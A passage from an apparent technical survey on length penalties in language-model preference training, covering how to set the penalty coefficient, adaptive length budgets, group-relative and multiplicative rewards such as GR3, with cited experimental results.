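The margin did not remove length bias from what the model learned. Park and colleagues treated β log(π/π₀) as a reward score and measured its dependence on length. They found little or no dependence on the original preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in scores on the policies' own answers, even with the margin. DPO seems to learn a preference for length that appears mainly on text unlike its training data.

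Repeated rounds of DPO can make the problem worse, because each round trains on the latest model's answers. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the model trained without a length term gave answers about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. Adding the term prevented most of that growth. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO itself is sensitive to length, and instead changes how it computes the likelihood of an answer. The paper reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

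A length penalty can also be used to select preference pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scores several answers with β log(π/π₀) − αL, then pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest. It sets α so that the chosen and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. DPO uses only which answer won, so the penalty matters only if it changes the selected pair, and the factor exp(−α/β) doesn't apply.

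### From machine translation to RLHF

Machine translation systems used per-word terms long before RLHF, but to make output longer. A translation model scores a sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its words, which are never above zero, so extra words can only lower the total. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) showed that translations could become far too short when the system searched widely for the highest-scoring sentence. In the paper's most extensive Russian–English search, 37% of the translations were empty, and the average output was less than a third of the correct length.

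To remedy this, they added a constant reward for each word, an idea they trace to 2002. In the notation used here, this is a penalty with a negative α. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls it a "word penalty" even though it rewards words. In the same Russian–English search, the reward brought output to 1.02 times the correct length and raised the BLEU score from 3.7 to 25.7.

The best reward per word was about 1.0 to 1.2 for French to English, but 0.35 to 0.48 for English to French. Murray and Chiang tuned it by raising it when translations were shorter than the references and lowering it when they were longer.

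*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained the policy on a modified version of the learned reward, so researchers could later add a length term without needing a new method. But they were slow to treat length as a separate problem. Singhal and colleagues cite six papers from 2020 to 2023, beginning with work on summarization, that reported that answers grew longer during RLHF. They write that the field largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO.

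By 2024, the penalty was part of open training recipes. *RLHF Workflow* trained an 8-billion-parameter model with iterative DPO, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers to each prompt. Answers became much longer, so the researchers tried ranking them by r − αL. Average answer length on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell by 42%. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard needs a length correction too, since a wordier model trained with a different reward model also scored higher on it than the concise model. That is plausible, but the shorter answers may also have left out important content. Scores rose on four of six academic benchmarks and fell on the other two, including grade-school maths.

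Reports from AI labs in 2025 and 2026 give little detail about fixed length penalties in preference training. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, describes a soft penalty for responses that approach the length cutoff, but Mistral used it in reinforcement learning for reasoning. A fixed penalty may now be less useful for chat because newer reward models' scores correlate less with length.

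## Choosing the penalty coefficient

Reward models score on different scales, and both scores and lengths shift during training. A penalty coefficient α that works in one run can therefore be far too small or far too large in another.

### The value that removes the correlation

A natural choice is the α that leaves the penalized score uncorrelated with length. Write σ_r and σ_L for the standard deviations of score and length, and ρ for their correlation. Subtracting the penalty changes the covariance to

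Cov(r − αL, L) = Cov(r, L) − α · Var(L),

which is zero when

α = Cov(r, L) / Var(L) = ρσ_r / σ_L.

This is also the slope of the best-fitting line through a plot of score against length. The estimate should compare responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change what the policy learns.

Suppose two reward models, A and B, score answers whose lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. Both models' scores have a correlation of 0.4 with length, but the standard deviation of B's scores is five times that of A's.

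| | σ_r | α that removes the correlation | Correlation left by α = 0.004 | Correlation left by α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.004 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Model B | 5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0 |

If A's coefficient is applied to B, most of the correlation between B's scores and length remains. Applying B's coefficient to A gives short answers the highest scores, and length alone explains three quarters of the variation in A's penalized scores.

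The right value also changes during training. If the policy trains on model A with α fixed at 0.004, and ρ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the policy's answers change, the formula gives 0.001. The penalty is then too high by 0.003 per token, and the penalized score has a correlation of −0.29 with length. Suppose two answers differ by 100 tokens, each has a typical score for its length, and both were equally likely before training. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the longer one only a twentieth as often as the shorter one. But if lengths also vary less, with σ_L falling from 100 to 25, the formula gives 0.004 again.

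Re-estimating α from each batch would track these changes, but estimates from small batches are noisy. In the example with ρ = 0.4, the standard error of the slope is about 0.0011 with 64 responses, more than a quarter of α. With 1,024 responses it is about 0.0003.

Zero correlation isn't always the right goal, either, because this α also removes any credit that longer answers deserve.

### The same coefficient on different reward models

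*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* provides the best evidence on whether one α transfers between reward models. It applied the same penalty, 0.001 per character, to dozens of them. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a known better answer, the penalty clearly raised the average accuracy of 33 conventional reward models. Part of that gain comes from the benchmark, because picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time.

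The penalty reduced the length preference but did not remove it. The mean absolute correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. For some models that strongly favored long answers, the penalty did not reverse any preferences.

In another test, eight reward models with strong length bias ranked 184 language models by their answers on AlpacaEval. The penalty usually brought these rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and human voters, but it worsened the ranking from internlm2-7b-reward and did not help the one from Eurus-RM-7b. The researchers also measured how much win rates varied when they told the same language models to be detailed or concise. After the penalty, this measure was 37.8% for Eurus-RM-7b and between 12.1% and 23.4% for the other seven.

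Reward scale explains much of this. A 600-character difference lowers the longer answer's score by 0.6, which rarely changes the ranking if a reward model's scores typically differ by several points. The same α had no effect on most of the 46 DPO-based rewards in the study. Those rewards are log-probability ratios summed over all tokens in an answer, and their absolute values are usually large.

The effect of a given coefficient also depends on how much the compared answers differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, but under 40% of AlpacaEval pairs do. The same coefficient therefore penalizes the longer answer more in a typical AlpacaEval comparison, and the penalty worked less well there. It worked well on the DPO training data, where about 80% of pairs differed by less than 600 characters because both answers came from the same model.

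Expressing α as a multiple of σ_r/σ_L removes the dependence on units, since the multiple that removes the correlation is ρ. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) similarly scales the length term to the spread of scores within each group of responses, measured from the 25th percentile to the top score. It uses the same strength settings with three different sources of reward.

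Even after rescaling, the value of ρ still has to be found. Fein and colleagues tested recent reward models on general instructions and found correlations close to zero, so the formula would give these models little or no length penalty, or even a small bonus for length.

### When lowering α doesn't soften the push

If a penalty shortens answers too quickly, lowering α may not help with GRPO and a verifiable reward. As the last section showed, α cancels whenever every response in a group is correct. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, calculated how strongly the penalty favors shorter answers in that case and tested the effect on training.

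In their method, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 − αf. The length score f rises from 0 to 1 as a response gets longer relative to the other correct responses to the same prompt. If all responses are correct and f is spread uniformly, then:

1. The rewards are uniform between 1 − α and 1.
2. Their mean is 1 − α/2.
3. Their standard deviation is α/√12.
4. The shortest response, with a reward of 1, gets the advantage (α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

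The value √3 depends on the uniform spread. With eight evenly spaced rewards, for example, the shortest response gets 1.53. But α cancels for any spread.

When Arora and Zanette trained with normalized advantages, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their main runs skip the division by the standard deviation, so each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other samples. With eight evenly spaced rewards, the shortest response gets an advantage of 4α/7, which is 0.03 for α = 0.05 and 0.23 for α = 0.4, so α again controls how strongly training favors short responses.

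Groups that mix right and wrong answers behave differently. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* derives the general formula for an additive penalty, which in the notation used here is

Aᵢ = [(rᵢ − mean r) − α(Lᵢ − mean L)] / √(σ_r² − 2α · Cov(r, L) + α²σ_L²).

Suppose the penalty lowers the reward by 0.01 for each standard deviation of length. In a group where half the answers are correct, σ_r is 0.5, so an answer one standard deviation longer than average loses about 0.02 of advantage. In a group where all are correct, σ_r is 0.01, so such an answer loses 1, or 50 times as much.

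The push toward short answers can therefore also grow as the model improves. If the model solves a problem half the time, eight samples are all correct in 0.4% of groups, compared with 66% if it solves the problem 95% of the time. A coefficient that seems harmless early in training may have a large effect later on the problems the model has learned to solve.

Results in the same paper fit this account. Two runs used Arora and Zanette's penalty. On MATH-500, the run with α = 0.01 averaged 1,349 tokens per response and 76.0% accuracy, and the run with α = 0.2 averaged 1,265 tokens and 60.5%. Ordinary GRPO averaged 5,788 tokens and 87.2%. Raising α twentyfold therefore shortened responses by only 6%. The coefficient still mattered, as expected from the formula for mixed groups, but even at 0.01 the penalty shortened responses by 77% and lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points relative to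 ordinary GRPO.

In preference training, a weaker version of this happens when all the answers to a prompt score about equally well.

### Running a sweep

The most direct way to choose α is to train with several values and plot each policy's quality against its average length. This rules out any policy that is both longer and worse than another. The remaining policies form the Pareto front, and the choice among them depends on how much quality one would give up for shorter answers. *ODIN* compared large grids of training runs this way.

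Arora and Zanette's sweep on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model shows how to read such a plot. Each cell gives accuracy, with average tokens in parentheses. Near the average length, one extra standard deviation of length lowers a correct answer's reward by about a quarter of α, so α is not a per-token penalty.

| α | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
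| Before training | 92.6% (1,626) | 93.3% (4,044) | 55.7% (13,173) |
| 0 | 93.6% (1,346) | 92.7% (3,340) | 53.7% (11,725) |
| 0.05 | 92.7% (943) | 92.3% (3,259) | 56.0% (10,768) |
| 0.1 | 91.7% (813) | 92.1% (2,824) | 51.3% (10,893) |
| 0.2 | 88.9% (249) | 88.3% (1,978) | 53.3% (9,209) |
| 0.4 | 82.3% (106) | 83.3% (1,719) | 51.3% (9,832) |

On MATH-500, every trained policy is on the Pareto front, since each increase in α lowers both length and accuracy. The policy trained with α = 0.1 loses the least accuracy relative to the length it saves, with responses 30% shorter and accuracy 1.2 points lower than before training. On AIME, only the policies trained with α = 0.05 and α = 0.2 are on the front. But each AIME score averages ten attempts at 30 problems, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

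The right α also depends on the policy. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 score by 4.4 points but a 1.5B model's by only 2.4. All these runs lasted about 100 training steps, and Arora and Zanette suspect that α = 0.4 did so badly partly because length fell too quickly for the model to adapt. A longer run or a gradual increase in α might give a different front. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) extends the sweep of the same penalty to α = 1, where an extremely long correct answer receives almost no reward.

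For chat, quality scores usually come from a judge that may favor long answers. Comparing policies of similar length, rather than picking the α with the highest raw win rate, avoids most of any such bias.

Researchers can first compare values of α without training, which takes less compute. They score a stored set of responses, subtract αL from each score, and see how the length of the top-scoring response changes with α. This shows whether training will initially favor longer or shorter responses, but not how long they will end up.

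### Setting a target length and adjusting α

It is often easier to choose how long answers should be than to choose a penalty per token. Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average length at or below a budget B. The standard tool is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty and searches for the coefficient α that just satisfies it.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out this method for RLHF in general, with a KL term and any number of constrained rewards. Using −L as the constrained reward gives the usual penalized reward r − αL. If lengths are roughly normal, as in the last section, reducing the average length from L₀ to B requires α of about β(L₀ − B)/s², where s is the standard deviation of length among responses to the same prompt. For example, reducing the average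 from 250 to 200 tokens with s = 60 and β = 0.04 requires α ≈ 0.00056. This is only a starting value, because real training runs don't reach the optimum.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, adjust the coefficient after every training step. Written as a price per token, their method uses the reward

r − α · max(0, L − B)

and then updates

α ← α + η(average L/B − 1),

keeping α between zero and a ceiling. The step size η sets how quickly α reacts. Suppose B is 2,000 tokens and η is 0.001 per 1,000 tokens. A batch averaging 4,000 tokens raises the price of 1,000 tokens by 0.001, while a batch averaging 1,800 lowers it by 0.0001. When α reaches zero, training continues as ordinary GRPO.

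With a plain linear penalty, without the max(0, …), the policy collapsed to extremely short outputs early in training, and its reward fell drastically. It later recovered, but ended up less accurate than the policy with the one-sided penalty (47.4% versus 48.3%) and produced longer outputs (3,281 tokens versus 2,119).

The ceiling on α prevents a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any α below 1/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed, is small enough. A reward model has no fixed score for "correct", so preference training needs some other ceiling, such as a multiple of σ_r/σ_L.

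Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B reasoning model with four budgets and left the other settings alone. The table averages four maths benchmarks.

| Budget in training | Accuracy | Average tokens in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Tighter budgets gave shorter answers, but the average length was above the budget in every case. The method holds the average down on the training prompts, where responses are capped at about 4,000 tokens. The test problems are harder and the cap is higher, so the answers are longer. The paper also proves a limit on how much accuracy the one-sided penalty can lose compared with the best policy within the budget. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, that limit is about 50 points, so the experiments are much better evidence than the proof.

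*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) uses nearly the same method and compares it with a constant coefficient. With a target of 4,000 tokens, α peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. Average length in training fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target. The target acted only as an upper limit because lowering α removed the pressure to be brief, but the correctness reward did little to encourage longer responses.

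On competition maths, the adaptive version beat the constant one by 2.4 points with a 1.5B model and by 1.1 points with a 4B model and a target of 12,000 tokens. It used fewer tokens both times. At a target of 8,000, the two were nearly identical. On two general-knowledge benchmarks, the constant version was slightly more accurate at the 12,000-token target. Li and colleagues tried only one constant per target, so a tuned constant might have matched the adaptive version.

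Another option is to set a minimum quality and reduce length as far as that allows. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises α while accuracy stays above a reference level, such as the model's accuracy before shortening, and lowers α when accuracy drops below it. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead shrinks the length budget while performance meets a set threshold.

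These rules need a trustworthy measure of quality, so they are risky when the reward model is biased toward length. If the reward score stands in for accuracy, removing padding lowers the score even when the answer is just as good, and the rule would then relax a penalty that was working.

Nearly all the tests of adaptive coefficients used maths problems. An exception is *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), which trained the chat model Zephyr-7B on preferences while constraining its average answer length to a range. The averages fell within the range in every case, and helpfulness improved. A lower limit guards against terseness, which an upper limit alone cannot do. Both limits apply to the average, though, so individual answers can still be too long or too short.

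Tuning α to hit a length target is also different from tuning it to remove length bias, because the resulting α depends on the chosen target. If the target is 200 tokens but the prompts need longer answers, the method will keep raising α beyond the value that offsets the bias until the answers fit.

### Switching the penalty on when length drifts

A simpler approach is to leave the penalty off until length becomes a problem. *Nemotron 3 Nano* added one after responses grew longer during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning. It rewarded responses that were shorter than others in the same group, with separate coefficients for the reasoning and the final answer. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

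A tolerance band applies the same idea to individual responses. Wang and colleagues used responses from the SFT model to set the limits of their band and the size of the penalty outside it, so training started with a penalty matched to the lengths the model already produced.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for turning a penalty off again. It describes training a model to find bugs in competitive-programming solutions, where the model can run code over several turns. In a comparison run with the penalty always on, median response length fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and the median number of turns from 10 to 7. The share of faulty programs for which the model found an input that exposed the bug also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%.

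They therefore alternated phases with and without the penalty to leave room for longer attempts. The alternating run had shorter responses and fewer timeouts than a run from the same checkpoint with no length control, and it avoided a late decline in reward.

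## Penalties that depend on success or on the other samples

A plain length penalty favors shorter answers regardless of their quality. Suppose answers score between 0 and 1 and the penalty α is 0.001 per token. A partly right answer that scores 0.5 and runs to 600 tokens drops to −0.1, while an empty response still scores 0. A smaller α makes such reversals rarer, but a bad answer still scores higher when it is shorter.

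The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model that reads a shopper's recent activity, writes a short rationale and predicts the shopper's next search query. Training on a graded quality score alone raised quality from 65.5% to 73.2%, but the median rationale grew from 52 tokens to 62. Results with a fixed additive length penalty looked better at first, with 72.8% quality and a median of 6 tokens. Then the model stopped writing rationales almost entirely, and quality fell to 64.8%, below its starting point. An AI judge rated the wording of the resulting queries higher than after quality-only training (0.81 versus 0.76), but rated how well the shopper's activity supported them much lower (0.39 versus 0.76).

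Several designs are meant to prevent this. Some penalize length only when the answer is correct, some compare a response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same prompt, and others multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting from it.

### Penalizing only correct answers

Arora and Zanette's penalty, introduced in the last section, applies only to correct answers, whose reward becomes

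1 − α · σ((L − m)/s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same prompt. A wrong answer scores 0 however short it is. Because σ never exceeds 1, keeping α below 1 ensures that even an extremely long correct answer scores above a wrong one.

Arora and Zanette analyze a simplified case in which the model can give any response any probability and every prompt has at least one correct response available. In this case, the best policy under this reward loses no accuracy. Real policies lose some accuracy, as the sweep in the last section showed. One likely reason is that a model that learns to write less on problems it can solve also writes less on problems it can't.

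Dividing by s causes a different problem. Near the average length, one extra token adds about α/(4s) to the penalty. With α = 0.2, that is 0.005 if s is 10 tokens but only 0.00005 if s is 1,000. The penalty per token therefore becomes very high on easy problems, where a confident model's answers all have similar lengths, and almost vanishes on hard problems, where lengths vary widely.

The rerun in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* shows this pattern. Compared with plain GRPO, α = 0.2 shortened answers by 78% on MATH-500 but by only 19% on the harder AIME 2024. When asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90° around the origin, one of the models trained to give shorter answers wrote a single line of faulty trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

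The rerun was harsher than the original experiments because it lasted 800 steps instead of about 100 and kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Arora and Zanette left out of their main runs.

A fixed target avoids the dependence on s. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced LASER, which adds a bonus α to the reward if the answer is correct and no longer than a target. In the paper's setup, a wrong answer scores −0.5, a correct one 1, and a correct one within the target 1.5. If the target is 4,096 tokens, correct answers of 300 and 3,000 tokens earn the same reward, so there is no incentive to shorten answers that already fit. LASER grew out of truncation methods, which treat an overlong answer as wrong, but it still gives an overlong answer full credit for being correct.

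One target rarely suits every problem, so an adaptive version sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by how many of their sampled answers are correct. Each class has its own target, which is updated during training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adaptive versions raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 6.1 points and used 63% fewer tokens. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested a released checkpoint of that size and found a similar reduction in tokens but almost no gain in accuracy (30.1%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model). The released checkpoint may not be the one that produced the 6.1-point gain.

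### Comparing lengths within a group

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a reward that depends on where a response falls between the shortest and longest responses to its prompt:

b = 0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min).

A correct response receives r + αb. A wrong one receives r + α · min(0, b), so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. If the responses have 400, 600 and 1,400 tokens, b is 0.5, 0.3 and −0.5. If the 400-token response is wrong, its length term is 0 instead of 0.5α. Because b depends on the lengths of the responses to the same problem, the answers to a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens don't all lose reward for exceeding a fixed limit.

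This still discourages long attempts at problems the model hasn't yet solved. The Kimi team found in preliminary experiments that the length reward could slow the first phase of training, so they trained without it before switching it on. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025) found that the length reward also made the model's reasoning less varied early in training, and addressed this by applying the reward only to correct answers.

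A single very long response can also nearly erase the differences in b among the other responses. With lengths of 400, 500, 600 and 4,000 tokens, b for the first three is 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44. *ERR+* (2026) tries to limit this effect by standardizing the lengths and passing them through tanh, which flattens at both ends. This limits the outlier's own penalty, but the outlier also inflates the standard deviation used to standardize the lengths, so it still shrinks the differences among the others.

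Purely relative rewards also keep favoring shorter responses without any fixed limit. The shortest correct response earns the full bonus even if all the responses are already too short, and the next group is then compared against shorter lengths. Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw a sign of this when they ran Arora and Zanette's penalty, which is also relative to the group. Early in training, accuracy fell while the total reward rose.

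### Multiplying instead of subtracting

In March 2026, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposed Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which replaces r with

r · S, where S = 1/(1 + αL/L_mean).

L_mean is the average length of the group's responses. With α = 1/3, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty affects only correct answers, because a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. With graded rewards, the penalty grows with the reward, so extra length lowers a good answer's score more than a poor one's.

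The difference shows up in the numerator of the GRPO advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If S is added to the reward, the numerator is

(r − mean r) + (S − mean S).

If the reward is multiplied by S, it is

r · (S − mean S) + mean S · (r − mean r) − Cov(r, S).

In the first expression, every response gets the same benefit from being shorter than the others. In the second, r scales that benefit. The table shows an example with a group of four responses and α = 1/3, with the advantages in the last three columns.

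| Response | r | L | S | No length term | r + S | r · S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, long | 0.9 | 700 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| B: good, average length | 0.8 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| C: poor, average length | 0.2 | 400 | 0.75 | −0.85 | −1.13 | −0.87 |
| D: worst, short | 0.1 | 100 | 0.92 | −1.13 | −0.86 | −1.12 |

Both length terms move B ahead of A, which is only slightly better and much longer. Adding S also puts the worst answer, D, ahead of C. Multiplying keeps C ahead, because D's brevity then adds only 0.016 to the numerator instead of 0.16.

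This protection requires better and worse answers in the same group. If all four responses had the same positive reward, r would cancel in GRPO's normalization, as α does under a plain penalty, and only length would determine the advantages. A group of equally poor answers would then push the policy toward shorter answers as strongly as a group of equally good ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes length control under GR3 as weak when rewards are low, but after normalization this is true only for comparisons within a group.

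Multiplication can also guard against outputs that are too short. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes pages, multiplies the content scores by a factor that falls when an output is much longer or much shorter than the reference. It also subtracts a penalty for overlong outputs, but not for short ones, because a subtracted penalty could rank an empty output above one that transcribes half the page.

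### When reward scores can be negative

A reward model's raw scores can be negative, and with multiplication, padding a bad answer would then raise its reward. With α = 1/3, a raw score of −2 becomes −1.5 for a response of average length and −1 for one three times as long. As with dividing by length, the results would also depend on the scores' arbitrary zero point.

For chat training, GR3 therefore first compares each response with a reference answer to the same prompt:

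r = σ(raw score − reference answer's raw score).

The result lies between 0 and 1. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, and any constant added to both raw scores cancels out.

The sigmoid also changes how much length matters during training. The chat runs used α = 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than the 0.33 used for maths and code. At this value, a response 50% longer than average loses less than 0.1% of its reward relative to an average one. If two answers score 0 and 1 points above the reference, their rewards are 0.50 and 0.73, and length hardly matters. If they score 7 and 8 points above it, their rewards differ by only 0.0006, and the better answer loses its advantage if it is 50% longer. The penalty should therefore start to matter once the policy scores well above the reference, which may be why answers in the chat runs first grew longer and then shrank.

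### The rule for setting α

A strong penalty can give even the best answers in a group a negative advantage, so that training makes them less likely. GR3's rule considers a typical best answer, one with the group's highest reward and average length, and requires that its advantage not be negative:

r_max/(1 + α) ≥ mean of r · S.

In the group of four above, the left side is 0.9/(4/3) = 0.675 and the right side is 0.353, so the rule holds easily. To set α, the researchers try several values at the start of training and keep the largest that satisfies the rule in nearly all groups (for example, 99.9%).

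The rule always fails when every response gets the top reward, unless all of them have the same length. For example, with α = 1/3, two correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens get rescaled rewards of 0.86 and 0.67. These average 0.76, while a correct response of average length would get 0.75. GR3 leaves such groups out of training. Even where the rule holds, it covers only a top-reward response of average length, and a longer one that is equally good can still have a negative advantage.

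On maths problems, the rule led to a sensible value of α. Setting α = 1 made answers much shorter but improved accuracy less. Values below 0.33 made answers longer without consistently improving accuracy.

### Results in chat training

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, using prompts from a public human-preference dataset. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, and each run lasted 400 steps with eight responses per prompt. The table gives benchmark scores, with average tokens in parentheses. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, but the Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length.

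| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| | GR3 | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| | GR3 | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GR3 matched or beat plain GRPO in all four comparisons, with answers about half as long. The Arena-Hard scores were not length-controlled, which probably makes that result more convincing, because a judge that favors long answers would have helped plain GRPO. GR3's scores there are only 0.1 and 2.2 points higher, so its advantage is mostly that its answers are shorter.

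The same paper reports that additive penalties failed. When the researchers added S to the reward instead of multiplying by it, length fell quickly and the task reward dropped at every weight they tried. Training with Kimi's length reward collapsed, and the paper omits those results. The researchers ran these baselines themselves, so the failures could partly reflect their setup. They attribute the failures to the lack of a gate, but Kimi's reward has a partial one, since wrong answers get no bonus for being short. The Kimi team also trained its own model with that reward, adding it only after training had begun.

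*LACONIC*'s plain linear penalty, described in the last section, also collapsed early but later recovered. Collapse is therefore a real risk of additive penalties, but not inevitable.

### An outside test of GR3

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* tested GR3 on Qwen3-4B with the same reward model, this time for 1,000 steps with three random seeds. Training on quality alone raised the average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0 and produced answers of 4,207 tokens, including reasoning. GR3 with α = 0.3 reached 29.2 with 2,824 tokens, so it kept about three quarters of the gain with a third fewer tokens. With α = 0.1, it kept 94% of the gain with 17% fewer tokens.

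That result looks worse than the original, but there was less padding to remove. Quality-only training had lengthened answers by just 11%, whereas plain GRPO had doubled their length in the original experiment. At α = 0.3, GR3 made answers 26% shorter than the starting model's. In the original chat runs, answers never got much shorter than the starting model's.

The test results are worse for the rule for α. Every value tried, up to 0.6, satisfied the rule in at least 99.9% of groups, yet α = 0.6 kept only 45% of the quality gain, so the rule would have allowed a penalty that was clearly too strong. The researchers had changed the sigmoid, using the group's median score as the reference and halving the differences, so the rule might work better with the original version.

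Part of the loss came from advantages that changed sign. With the reward model's scores, GR3 flipped the sign of 5% of advantages. Setting those advantages to zero during training raised the share of the quality gain that GR3 kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, at nearly the same length.

### Designs for graded scores

Arora and Zanette's penalty, LASER and Kimi's length reward all depend on whether an answer is correct, but a reward model's score has no built-in threshold for correctness. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tried adding a threshold for chat, so that only answers scoring above it were penalized for length. Every threshold it tested led to lower task reward than plain GRPO, and answers became shorter than the starting model's.

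The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes penalizing the shopping model's predictions only when their quality score passed a calibrated threshold, and only for rationale tokens beyond a fixed budget. The score combines agreement with the shopper's real query, support in the shopper's activity and an AI judge's rating. Final quality was 74.0%, compared with 64.8% when the penalty applied regardless of quality. Setting a budget for each input and using an adaptive penalty coefficient raised it to 75.7%, with a median of 20 rationale tokens.

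Switching to a multiplied reward brought quality to 78.6% with 14 tokens. This step also added a safeguard to keep clearly better answers ahead of worse ones, so multiplication may not explain the whole result. The evaluator that produced these scores also supplied part of the training reward, which could have inflated the gains.

Multiplying by a length penalty works with any graded reward that can't be negative. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video platform. Its rewrites kept getting longer while most reward measures improved. The team then multiplied the reward by min(target length/L, 1) raised to a small power, and by a further factor if the rewrite hit the length limit. They trained two models on the same week of data, one with these factors and one without. The factors cut average length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9 and the share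 of rewrites hitting the limit from 82% to 38%. The rewrites also became more relevant to the videos people had clicked on. The team did not compare these factors with a subtracted penalty.

Nemotron 3 Nano's length control also works with graded scores, including negative ones. Besides the group-relative terms from the last section, it has a bonus, described in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. The responses with the shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer get this bonus only if their quality is in roughly the top fifth of the group. The main length terms have no quality requirement, so a poor answer can still gain from them. In the outside test, this method kept 74.9% of the quality gain with 32% fewer tokens, almost the same as GR3, so an additive method can do about as well as a multiplicative one.

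The same paper's own method keeps length out of the reward altogether. It first computes each response's advantage from quality alone. Among the responses with positive advantages, it then adds a bonus to those that are shorter than average:

new Aᵢ = Aᵢ + α_g · hᵢ.

Here hᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the response gets shorter. The strength α_g is larger when the good responses in a group have similar scores, so brevity counts for more when they differ little in quality. Responses with negative advantages get no bonus, and no advantage can change sign. This method kept all of the quality gain with 32% fewer tokens and beat GR3 with each of the three seeds. With a constant α_g, it kept only 82% of the gain. Again, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves.

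## Three meanings of length normalization

Researchers use "length normalization" for three operations that act on different parts of training: dividing a response's log-probability, its training loss, or its reward score by its length. Some papers also apply the term to methods that do none of these. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) lists Park and colleagues' method as "Length-normed DPO", although their loss adds a length term and does not divide by length. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", although the standard loss sums over tokens without dividing by length.

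### Dividing the log-probability

DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), is a sum over the tokens of a response. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the tokens in both the chosen and rejected responses by 0.01 on average. A chosen response of 300 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.3, and a rejected response of 100 tokens has 0.1. The margin of 0.2 comes entirely from length, since the policy has not learned to favor the chosen wording.

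Length-normalized DPO replaces the margin with

(β/L₊) · log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − (β/L₋) · log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)).

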